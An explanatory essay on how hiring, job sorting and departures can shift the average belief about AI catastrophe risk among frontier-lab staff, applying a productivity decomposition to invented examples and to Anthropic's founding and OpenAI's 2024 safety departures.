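# How hiring, job sorting and departures shape beliefs about risk inside AI labs

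## How average belief shifts when nobody changes their mind

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their staff do capabilities work, which is research and engineering that makes AI systems more able. Others do safety work, which is research or policy work meant to make AI systems controllable and prevent harm. People in both kinds of job often have a view on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or permanent loss of control, and many state it as a probability, called here their risk belief. A lab's average belief is the mean of the risk beliefs of everyone who works there at one time.

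Average belief about risk inside a lab matters outside it, because staff help decide which dangers to test for and when a model is ready for release, and outsiders often treat their opinions as those of the people closest to the technology. That average can fall over two years without anyone changing their mind, because the lab now employs different people. This is a composition effect. A within-person change is a change in the belief of someone who worked at the lab at both the start and the end of the period. An observer who has only the two averages cannot tell these apart, and might conclude that staff saw reassuring evidence or talked themselves into comfort even when nobody's belief changed.

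### The arithmetic

Economists met the same problem in the study of industries. The average productivity of a country's manufacturers can rise because firms improve, but also because weak firms close and strong ones open. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, separated these contributions with a short identity. With employees in the place of firms and risk beliefs in the place of productivity, it becomes:

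change in average =
(stayers' later mean − stayers' earlier mean)
+ (hires' share of later staff) × (hires' mean − stayers' later mean)
− (leavers' share of earlier staff) × (leavers' mean − stayers' earlier mean)

Stayers are on the staff at both dates, hires only at the later date, and leavers only at the earlier one. The later staff consists of stayers and hires, so the later average equals the stayers' later mean plus the hires' share of the staff times the gap between the hires' mean and the stayers' mean. Likewise, the earlier average equals the stayers' earlier mean plus the leavers' share times the gap between the leavers' mean and the stayers' mean. Subtracting the earlier average from the later one gives the identity, which holds for any numbers and regardless of why people join or leave.

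In a hypothetical lab with 100 staff, twenty put the risk at 30% and eighty put it at 5%, so the average is 10%. Over the next year, ten of the worried twenty leave, and the lab hires 60 people who all put the risk at 5%. Nobody changes their mind, so the 90 stayers average 7.78% at both dates and contribute nothing to the change. The ten leavers were a tenth of the original staff and averaged 22.22 points above the stayers, so departures lower the average by 2.22 points. The 60 hires are 40% of the later staff of 150 and average 2.78 points below the stayers, so hiring lowers it by another 1.11 points. Overall, the average falls by a third, to 6.67%.

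Ten departures shifted the average here twice as much as sixty hires, because the leavers' beliefs were so far from those of the people who stayed. The median is 5% at both dates, so a survey that reported only medians would show no change, even though the worried share of the staff fell from one in five to one in fifteen.

Hiring and departures can also hide an opposite change in the beliefs of the people who stay. Suppose the same people leave and arrive, but each of the 90 stayers raises their risk estimate by 3 percentage points. The stayers' term is then +3, hiring contributes −2.31 and departures −2.22, so the average still falls from 10% to 8.47%.

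Melitz and Polanec compare hires with stayers at the later date, and leavers with stayers at the earlier date. Two older methods that they review use one benchmark for all the groups. Griliches and Regev (1995) took the midpoint of the earlier and later overall averages, while Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001) took the earlier overall average. For the invented lab all the methods add up to the same fall, but they divide it differently:

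| Contribution, in points | Melitz and Polanec | Griliches and Regev | Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 0 | +0.17 | +0.67 |
| Hires | −1.11 | −1.33 | −2.00 |
| Leavers | −2.22 | −2.17 | −2.00 |
| Total | −3.33 | −3.33 | −3.33 |

Both older methods show a positive contribution from the stayers, though no stayer's belief changed, entirely because the stayers' share of the staff shrank. In Slovenian manufacturing, where productivity rose by 40 to 50% between 1995 and 2000, Melitz and Polanec found that this kind of bias in measuring entry and exit accounted for up to 10 percentage points of the growth.

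The bias is largest when everyone's beliefs are changing at once, which fairly describes opinion about AI. Suppose news raises every risk belief by 5 points, inside and outside the lab, while the lab replaces a fifth of its staff with people whose beliefs match those of the people they replace. Using the earlier average as the benchmark attributes one point of the rise to hiring. Using stayers as the benchmark attributes none, which is correct because the new people believe the same things as their colleagues.

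The split is an accounting method and doesn't predict what would have happened otherwise. Had the ten worried staff stayed, the same 60 hires would have lowered the average by 1.88 points instead of 1.11, because they would have joined a more worried group. Counting each person equally is also a choice. Melitz and Polanec weight firms by market share, and they split the stayers' term further into a change in the unweighted mean and a change in the covariance between market share and productivity. A lab's average could similarly weight each person by their influence over decisions. If the worried twenty hold 20% of the influence, the weighted average is 10%. A reorganization that cuts their share of influence to 10% lowers the average to 7.5%, even if nobody joins, leaves or changes their mind.

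### Why belief might decide who joins and who leaves

Turnover can shift the average belief only if leavers or hires differ on average from stayers. Organizational psychology offers a general reason to expect that they do, the attraction-selection-attrition model, which Benjamin Schneider proposed in 1987. In this model, people apply to organizations that seem to suit them, organizations pick applicants who resemble the people already there, and those who fit badly tend to leave. Schneider (2020), in *People Management in Work Organizations*, wrote that what an organization is depends on the people it attracts, the people it selects and the people who remain. Schneider's examples include accounting firms and advertising agencies, which differ because different kinds of people enter the two occupations, and the failed merger of Chrysler and Mercedes, which Schneider attributed to the different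 kinds of people in the two companies.

On this account, the people in an organization become more alike psychologically over time. Their beliefs spread less widely, but whether the average rises or falls depends on who the misfits are. In the invented lab, the worried are the minority, so the average falls, and the standard deviation of risk beliefs shrinks from 10 points to about 6.2. At an organization where most people put the risk at 30%, the same process would drive out the unworried and raise the average.

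The early evidence for the attraction-selection-attrition model was weak. *Do People Make the Place?* tested the attraction step by comparing people who had job offers from two organizations, grouped by which offer they accepted. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* tested the attrition step and found no relationship between personality similarity and leaving.

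Better data have since given it more support. In *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025) used a German panel survey that recorded the personality traits and occupations of the same people between 2005 and 2017, and divided them into joiners, stayers and leavers. People with similar personalities joined similar occupations, and those who least resembled their fellow workers were more likely to leave. People who stayed in similar occupations also grew more alike, so work was changing them too. The pattern held in all four periods they examined. However, the study is about personality and occupation, and unlike a trait such as extraversion, a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe can change in an afternoon.

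Researchers may also attribute to belief an effect that has another cause. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, point out that people react to one another's age, education and occupation as well as to personality. A study that measures only personality may therefore attribute a quarrel between occupational groups over money and status to a clash of personalities. Studies of AI labs could make a similar error. Suppose that safety staff tend to believe the risk is higher than their colleagues do, and that a safety team loses a dispute over computing resources. If its members then resign, the identity will correctly show a fall in the average, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they left because of their beliefs about catastrophe.

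*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, says that people who dislike where an organization is going can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and object, which he calls voice. Loyalty holds people back from exit and so gives voice time to work. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would have objected most forcefully. When a public school declines, for example, the parents most concerned about education move their children to private schools, and the public school loses its most demanding critics. Likewise, when worried staff leave a lab, their estimates of risk drop out of the average at once. Their arguments also disappear from meetings, and colleagues who no longer hear them may later change their own beliefs.

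Whether someone leaves a lab is weak evidence of how risky they think AI is. Two people may both put the risk at 30%, yet one resigns to avoid taking part in the work while the other stays to try to change it. Hirschman recognized that some members stay in a deteriorating organization because its harm will reach them whether or not they belong to it. People who think AI might cause human extinction are in that position because resigning would not protect them, so their belief could keep them at the lab.

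The burden of speaking up also matters, and Hirschman revised his view of it. The book treated voice as a chore that people keep to a minimum. After the protests over the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings, Hirschman came to think that people sometimes seek out voice and find it fulfilling. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, later treated the choice as a game. In the model, exit has drawbacks, and the leadership can prevent it by choosing a suitable policy. Voice, the members' capacity to take part in setting policy, has drawbacks too, but it gives them a share of what everyone gains when exit does not happen. On this view, a resignation reflects the policy on offer as much as the person's beliefs. A lab that gave its worried staff more of what they wanted could keep them without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

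Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and rationality, took the argument furthest in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), which supplied the image that discussions of AI labs tend to borrow. He asked why cults were said to become more fervent after a failed prophecy, when one would expect them to lose heart. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance: people who have given up their property for a belief cannot bear to have been wrong, so they find new reasons to hold it. Yudkowsky proposed that the group might become more extreme even if none of its members did. Physicists cool a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Similarly, the sceptical members of a cult leave first after a failure, which raises the average fervour of those who remain.

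*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* gives two other cases. When followers of the novelist Ayn Rand learned of her affair with Nathaniel Branden, many of them went with Branden to a looser version of the doctrine, and the most devoted stayed with Rand. On a transhumanist mailing list, a small faction insulted the libertarians until most of them left, and the list moved to the left. Yudkowsky combined two processes in these stories. The first is the composition effect, which requires only that the moderates leave. The second begins after they leave, when the remaining members hear arguments from only one side and may become more extreme themselves. The identity would include that later change in the stayers' term.

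When doubters leave an AI lab, the effect on the average belief about risk depends on what the group believes. If the group believes the lab can build powerful AI safely enough, the doubters are the worried staff, and their departure lowers the average estimate of risk. In a group that believes AI will probably be catastrophic, the doubters are the optimists, and their departure raises it.

The cult that Yudkowsky's essay uses as its classic case has turned out to be a bad example. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, went back to the archives on Dorothy Martin, who told followers that a flood would come on December 21, 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue them. The psychologists who infiltrated the group reported in *When Prophecy Fails* that its members kept their belief and began to seek converts. Kelly found that they had sought converts well before the date, that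 Martin recanted and that the group soon dissolved. A forum post, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, noted that this should affect Yudkowsky's essay, which relies on the book, and it does weaken the essay's starting point. Kelly adds that accounts of cults surviving failure suffer from a selection effect of their own, since a cult that has survived is easier to study than one that has vanished. The arithmetic still holds for any group that loses its moderates, but anyone who invokes evaporative cooling has to show, case by case, that the moderates left and in what numbers.

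Sometimes too few people leave a group for their departure to explain a change in its average belief. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs current example*, a forum discussion, concerned a polygamous sect whose members had reportedly accepted a ban on sex until their leader's prison walls crumbled. One participant said departures could not explain the change because only 1% of the sect had left. When 1% of a group leaves, the average on a scale from 0 to 100 can move by at most one point, and it moves that far only if the leavers were all at one end of the scale and everyone else was at the other. The same check works for any wave of resignations from a lab, including OpenAI's in 2024, if the number of people who left and the number there beforehand are known.

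### Four explanations for the same shift

Suppose two surveys, taken two years apart, find that the average probability of catastrophe given by a lab's staff has fallen. If selection explains the whole drop, everyone who answered both surveys gave the same answer each time. The average fell because new hires arrived less worried than the staff who stayed, or because the staff who left were already more worried. To establish this, a researcher would need to know what each person believed when they joined and at later points, including people who have since left.

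The staff may instead have changed their minds on the job. Colleagues may have persuaded them, or they may have persuaded themselves, since it is uncomfortable to think that one's own well-paid work endangers the world. In that case, individuals' answers would change after they join. The best test is to compare people who accepted an offer from the lab with people who held similar beliefs at the time but declined one. If those who accepted become less worried over the next few years and those who declined do not, the job is the likely cause. The German findings on personality show that sorting and change at work can happen together, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

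Silence can change what staff say about risk without changing what they believe. They may fear for their jobs or their shares in the company, or simply dislike seeming gloomy to colleagues. A researcher could test for this by comparing the answers people give anonymously with those they give under their own names, or by comparing what people say before and after they leave. If someone's stated estimate jumps from 5% to 30% in the week after their last day, earlier silence is a more likely explanation than a sudden change of mind. Worried staff may also decline to answer a survey at all, which causes nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from people who do not.

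The remaining explanation is new evidence, which would be the best reason for beliefs to shift. Safety techniques may have worked better than people expected, or new models may have behaved better than they feared. If so, outsiders and former staff who see the same evidence should shift in the same direction at about the same time. But lab employees see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders do not, so a gap between the two groups could mean that insiders know more or that the job has made them judge risk more leniently. People who have just left can help distinguish these possibilities, because they saw what their colleagues saw until they left.

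The stayers' term of the identity combines the effects of persuasion, silence and new evidence, so even with perfect records the formula can separate selection from those three explanations but cannot separate the three from one another. It can also miscount when surveys are far apart. An engineer at the invented lab might report 5% in January, see an alarming test result in March, move to 30% and resign in April. If the next survey is in December, the records show the departure of someone at 5%, below the stayers' mean, so the resignation counts as raising the lab's average, and the evidence that led the engineer to leave is not recorded.

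No public dataset follows the risk beliefs of the same lab employees as they join, stay and leave. Researchers therefore have to infer the size of each term for real labs, and often its sign, from surveys taken at one date, public statements and what people do.

Selection can mislead an organization even when everyone in it is honest. Suppose 100 people have the same training and the same evidence, and half put the risk at 5% and half at 25%. Their average is 15%. If only the people at 5% are willing to work at a lab, the lab's average is 5%. Each of them sincerely reports an estimate they formed before the lab paid them anything, so anyone looking for self-deception would find none. Pooled judgments are often more accurate than those of a one-sided subset, and if 15% is the better estimate here, the lab underrates the risk by 10 percentage points. The staff will have trouble noticing, since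 everyone they work with has independently reached the same view.

Selection can also raise the average estimate of risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1% is unlikely to join a group that campaigns to stop AI development, and a lab that recruits by talking about danger may attract people who are more worried than their peers elsewhere. An average shaped by selection can be higher or lower than the true risk, and a fall from 10% to 6.67% could even bring it closer.

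The remedy depends on the cause. Anonymous surveys and whistleblower protections help when staff keep their concerns to themselves. Review by people with no stake in the company may catch reasoning biased by the job. None of these corrects for selection, which can shift the average belief even when everyone speaks openly and reasons well. To correct for selection, a lab would have to compare its staff's estimates with those of equally informed people who turned down its offers or have left.

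## The researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic

OpenAI (2020) announced on December 29 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues for a new project, which would probably do less product development and more research. The project became Anthropic, and the group took its views about risk from one frontier lab to another.

Accounts differ on how many people left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and now Anthropic's president, said in an interview before a Stanford audience that seven people left together and others followed shortly afterwards (McDowell, 2026). Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal wrote in a 2026 article, reprinted by To Vima, that the two Amodeis left with nearly a dozen others. On a forum thread from the time, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, readers listed Jack Clark, Chris Olah,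 Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and several more. They also listed Jacob Jackson, who left for a project of his own, so not everyone who quit that winter went to Anthropic.

Hagey and Jin report that OpenAI had about 60 employees in 2017, and Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gives a figure of 375 for February 2023. If its headcount in late 2020 was between those figures, the 13 people who left made up about 3% to 22% of the staff. If they had put the risk 30 points higher than the people who stayed, their exit would have lowered OpenAI's average estimate by about 1 to 6.5 points.

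### Safety, direction and trust

The founders have mostly said they left to pursue a research plan. Dario told Fortune (2023) that a group inside OpenAI had a strong shared belief after making GPT-2 and GPT-3, its early language models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he described the founders' bet as "scaling plus safety". They expected larger models to be central to progress in AI and wanted to do safety research on those models, in an organization that made every strategic decision with this in mind. Daniela said at Stanford that they were running towards something rather than away from something, and that their time at OpenAI had "pre-selected" them for an interest in the same vision.

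Dario's early public statements about catastrophe were mild and too vague to imply a probability. He told the Future of Life Institute that the argument for AI as a threat to humanity seemed "at least potentially legitimate", but he doubted the value of talking about it a lot at the time.

Karen Hao gives a starker account in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*. She writes that the founders fundamentally disagreed with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its other executives over how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilization. Dario also thought Altman had been less than open about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and saw such conduct as a danger to humanity because of what OpenAI was building. In a 2021 Financial Times article that Matuschak quotes in *Anthropic AI*, two people familiar with the split said it followed differences over OpenAI's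 direction after the same deal, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. In June 2026 Dario cited distrust and dishonesty, according to a summary of a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

Hagey and Jin also describe years of quarrels over power and credit. In 2018 Dario agreed to stay at OpenAI on the condition that two of its co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge. He later learned that Altman had told the pair they could fire him. Dario fought to keep Brockman from working on the language models and felt that Altman underplayed Dario's part in them. When Altman asked him to stay in late 2020, Dario said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. But he also wrote a long memo in his last weeks that contrasted companies built around selling products with companies that do safety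 research for the public good. He wrote that the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lawyers asked about a memo in which Sutskever had written that Dario wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that Dario's conditions seemed unfair and that Altman should have rejected them, but admitted not knowing exactly what they were. Sutskever was not a neutral witness, being one of the two people Dario wanted out of charge. In *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Drew attributed the siblings' departure to differences over how to run an AI startup given the speed and risks of the technology.

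These reasons are compatible, since anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone has more cause to care whether the chief executive is trustworthy. But they have different effects on the average risk belief at OpenAI. If the founders left only over who reported to whom, they may have held the same risk beliefs as everyone else, in which case their leaving would not have changed the average. Dario's terms also fit Gehlbach's model of exit, because Altman might have kept the group by conceding authority.

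There is fairly good evidence that the founders worried more about catastrophe than the executives they left behind. There is much less evidence about how they compared with the rest of OpenAI's staff, and the composition effect depends on that comparison.

### Two labs in one industry

An invented lab has 150 people. Fifteen put the risk at 40% and 135 put it at 8%, so the lab's average is 11.2%. Eleven of the 15 then leave to start a new lab. The old lab now has four people at 40% and 135 at 8%, so its average falls to 8.9%, while the new lab's average is 40%. The industry's average stays at 11.2% because the same 150 people still work in it and their beliefs haven't changed. If the eleven had gone to universities or campaign groups instead, both the old lab's average and the industry's would have fallen to 8.9%.

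Someone who observes only the old lab cannot tell these outcomes apart. Averaging the two labs' averages gives 24.5%, more than double the true figure, because it gives the eleven people at one lab as much weight as the 139 at the other.

People who move to a rival lab keep building frontier models. Daniela Amodei said that all seven Anthropic founders had done a mix of capabilities, safety and policy work at OpenAI, and several had worked on GPT-3. Their move did not change the average view of risk across the industry, and it gave OpenAI a capable competitor.

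OpenAI was also hiring. Readers of *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* wondered how much research on aligning AI with human intentions would remain there, especially after another researcher, Paul Christiano, left. One reply noted that Jan Leike had recently joined to lead that work. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao describes how members of a growing community worried about AI joined Anthropic and replenished OpenAI's safety staff at the same time, partly because online forums urged them to join labs that seemed to need watchdogs. In the invented example, if the old lab replaces the eleven people who left with eleven outsiders at 40%, its average returns to 11.2% and the industry's rises to 13.2%. A split can therefore raise the industry's average level of worry if worried outsiders take the jobs it opens up.

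Later moves between the labs can shift the average belief at both in the same direction, even if nobody changes their mind. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the humorist who reportedly joked that people who left Oklahoma for California in the Depression raised the average intelligence of both states. It also occurs in medicine, when a better scan finds small hidden tumours in patients whose cancer doctors had classed as early. Those patients move into the late-stage group, where they are healthier than most, and average survival improves in both groups although nobody lives longer.

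Suppose the old lab hires a researcher who puts the risk at 20%, which raises its average to 9.0%. When the researcher moves to the new lab, the old lab's average drops back to 8.9% and the new lab's falls from 40% to 38.3%, while the industry's average stays at 11.3%. Both labs' averages fall whenever someone whose estimate lies between them moves from the lab with the lower average to the one with the higher average. If the same person moves back, both averages rise.

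Anthropic's later recruitment could be a case of this, but its founding was not, because the new lab had no earlier average to change. Anthropic's origins suggest that its staff are more worried on average than those at OpenAI and DeepMind, though nobody has measured this. If they are, then each recruit from those labs who is more worried than the old lab's average but less worried than Anthropic's lowers the average at both. Surveys could then show concern falling at each lab even though no individual had become less worried.

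### Hiring for the mission

Anthropic had about 35 staff in March 2022. Daniela told the Future of Life Institute that they were united by a desire to reduce the risks and increase the benefits of AI, and by scientific curiosity about how AI systems work. Some identified as effective altruists, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and worried especially about long-term harms. Others cared more about harms already under way. Dario called trust and common purpose a "superpower", because people who share a goal do not fight over computing resources.

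Under Schneider's model, such a policy would produce a staff that thinks alike, but Anthropic was already hiring for other qualities. It was short of engineers in 2022 and invited applications from people with no background in machine learning. In November 2024, according to Contrary Research, Dario said the company was focusing on senior hires from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast. These criteria test ability, and a physicist can meet them with any view of the risk.

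Anthropic has since grown much larger. The headcounts below come from the Future of Life Institute, Pasricha, Contrary Research and, for the rough 2026 figure, Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026). The last column uses invented beliefs, with each of the seven founders at 40% and everyone else at 8%.

| Date | Staff | Seven founders' share | Average belief (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 35 | 20% | 14.4% |
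| Start of 2023 | 85 | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| November 2024 | 950 | 0.7% | 8.2% |
| June 2026 | 5,000 | 0.1% | 8.0% |

Most of the dilution of the founders' estimates happens early. By the time a lab has 300 people, the average depends almost entirely on whom the founders hired. If every newcomer also put the risk at 40%, the average would stay at 40% however large the lab grew.

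The jobs labs now fill give some reason to expect dilution. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that six frontier labs, including Anthropic, increasingly resemble large technology companies. Recruiting and human resources make up 9.2% of their staff, finance 5.1% and legal work 2.3%, all higher shares than at the established companies. People in these jobs may care about the mission as much as any researcher does, but fewer of them probably chose their profession because of AI risk.

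Influence has not spread out in the same way. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. If the founders in the invented example hold half the influence, the influence-weighted average is 24%, however many people the company employs. Mowshowitz also complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, but a document written for investors is poor evidence of what anyone at the company believes.

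### Who moves where

The most widely quoted figures on staff flows come from an earlier report by the same investment firm, SignalFire (2025). Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1 (Fortune, 2025). Zeki Data, a British company, produced newer figures by using public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

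| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still employed after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | 80% | 67% | 78% |
| Hires per departure (Zeki) | 22 in 2025 | 5.7 in 2025 | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) | 152% | 97% | 27% |

The retention figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic had 85 staff at the start of 2023, so its figure is probably based on around a hundred people, and its two-point lead over DeepMind could be chance. The 13-point gap with OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance. SignalFire's 2026 report has no new retention figures for individual labs.

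The 8-to-1 ratio is partly due to OpenAI's size, because a bigger lab has more people who might leave. In late 2023 OpenAI had 770 staff and Anthropic had 300. If equal shares of each had moved to the other, the flow would have been about 2.6 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Adjusting for size therefore leaves a real preference for Anthropic of roughly 3 to 1, which is still large. SignalFire said that some of the movement was to be expected, because Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind's larger, longer-serving team was ready to move.

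The number of hires per departure also tends to be higher at labs that are growing faster. With Anthropic's figures of 152% growth in a year and 22 hires for each departure, a lab loses about 7% of its starting headcount. With OpenAI's figures, it loses about 21%. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, but they suggest that people left Anthropic at about a third of the rate they left OpenAI. At this pace, about 60% of Anthropic's research staff at the end of a year would have joined during it. In the identity for changes in the average, the term for hires could then easily outweigh the term for leavers. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in 2023 but now hires about two, so who leaves matters much more there than it did then.

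### Pay, shares and research freedom

These figures don't show why anyone moved. Leike and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman went to Anthropic in 2024, as Wccftech reported, but two well-known safety researchers can't represent everyone who made that move. Five current and former DeepMind employees, explaining the recent departures to Nolan, cited large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, but not fear of catastrophe.

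Salary alone doesn't explain Anthropic's success well. According to OODA Loop, Dario refused to match Meta's enormous offers in 2025 and said that employees were staying anyway. But they also owned part of a fast-growing private company, so staying may have been the profitable choice. OpenAI relied on shares too. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reported that at the start of 2026, OpenAI was offering more stock-based pay than its competitors and letting new employees take ownership of their options sooner.

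Anthropic's planned listing, for which it submitted a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), could partly test whether shares were the main attraction for researchers who joined from DeepMind. People who join after a listing cannot profit from the jump in value that early employees hope for. If DeepMind's researchers keep choosing Anthropic at the same rate when other labs offer similar pay, shares were not the main attraction.

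Research freedom is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. DeepMind tightened its review of papers and put a six-month embargo on some of its generative AI work. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and then had to build products for Google. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, have left. One of them, the Nobel laureate John Jumper, joined Anthropic in June 2026, and two colleagues soon followed. DeepMind had reassigned most of the 29 in the preceding year, many to its commercial Gemini models.

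OpenAI's 2020 announcement similarly described the founders' plans as less product development and more research. Wanting to choose their own research would explain their departure about as well as fear of catastrophe does, and many of them probably had both motives. The people who have since joined them from DeepMind may share only the first motive.

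## OpenAI's departures in 2024

A little over three years after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, another group of safety staff began to leave the company. These departures are better documented than the earlier ones. One former employee counted the safety staff who remained, reporters gave OpenAI's headcount before and after, and several of those who left publicly explained why. But nobody measured the risk beliefs of the people who left, or of the much larger number who joined.

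### The board crisis and the staff letter

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Data Center Dynamics listed the four remaining directors as Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board had come to doubt whether it could trust what Altman told it.

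By the end of the following Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). Altman returned within days, and Sutskever apologized for his part in the firing. Goldman reports in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that three directors who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) lost their seats. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

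The letter is weak evidence of what staff believed about risk, even though 97% of them signed it. It accused the directors of handling the firing badly and of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI, and staff could agree with that whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or 50%. Only 23 people did not sign, so if about 30 employees were then working on AGI safety, as a count described below suggests, at least seven of them must have signed. Miles Brundage, who later led the company's work on preparing for AGI, was one of the earliest signatories, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Obsolete also spoke to a signatory who changed their mind after more information came out.

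### Who left, and the reasons they gave

William Saunders, a safety researcher, resigned in February 2024. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI's superalignment meltdown*, he gave no public reason at the time, apparently because an exit agreement prevented him from doing so.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, quit in April 2024. Some reports wrongly date his exit to 2023. He had hoped that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI. He told Vox, as quoted by The Decoder, that he gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

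In the same month, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Both belonged to the Superalignment team, which the company had set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control machines far more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking information (Hetzner 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). DailyAI adds that OpenAI had produced no evidence of wrongdoing, and that insiders suspected the company had singled the two men out for being allies of Sutskever. Either way, the company chose who left, so these two exits were not self-selection.

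Sutskever and Jan Leike, who ran the Superalignment team together, announced their resignations on May 14. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Later that week, Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He had been disagreeing with the leadership about the company's core priorities, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Anyone inferring the two men's beliefs about risk from these statements would guess that they differed widely.

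John Schulman, a co-founder, took over the Superalignment work from Leike and then moved to Anthropic in August. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he wanted to focus more on safe AI. Others who left that summer had different complaints. Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on GPT-2, left in July and later told Vox that profit had taken over the original nonprofit's mission. Suchir Balaji left in August because he believed that OpenAI was breaking copyright law and that chatbots did society more harm than good. On September 25, three senior executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, announced that they were leaving. Altman called these exits amicable and uncoordinated.

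Brundage announced his resignation on October 23. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted time for research he could not do at the company, fewer limits on what he published, and more independence. He thought his position had probably biased his analysis. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, but he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find that controversial. He still advised most people who could work at OpenAI to do so.

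Meyer suggests a motive for leaving that Brundage did not mention. OpenAI had narrowed his job over the years as it hired senior policy staff, and it had just given his economics team to a new chief economist. People in Silicon Valley call this "getting layered", and it happens to early employees of fast-growing companies regardless of their views on AI.

Richard Ngo, another governance researcher, followed three weeks later. Data Center Dynamics reported that he said his decision had "no single main driver". In a message quoted in Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he said that unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world. Steven Adler, a safety lead, announced in January 2025 that he had left. Fortune (2025) reported that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development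 and wondered whether humanity would survive until his retirement.

Adler's statement expresses fear of catastrophe more clearly than the others. Kokotajlo, Leike and Ngo wrote mainly about OpenAI's conduct or priorities. None of the resignation statements gives a numerical estimate of the risk.

### The teams that closed

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it 20% of the company's existing computing resources. According to Obsolete, Fortune later reported that the team never received that share. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the team's members moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects.

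The AGI Readiness team, which Brundage led, closed when he left in October. Its economists went to work under the new chief economist, and the rest of its staff joined other teams. Some of its projects passed to a new Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, which was meant to promote OpenAI's aim of making AGI benefit everyone. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had transferred the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam chief futurist.

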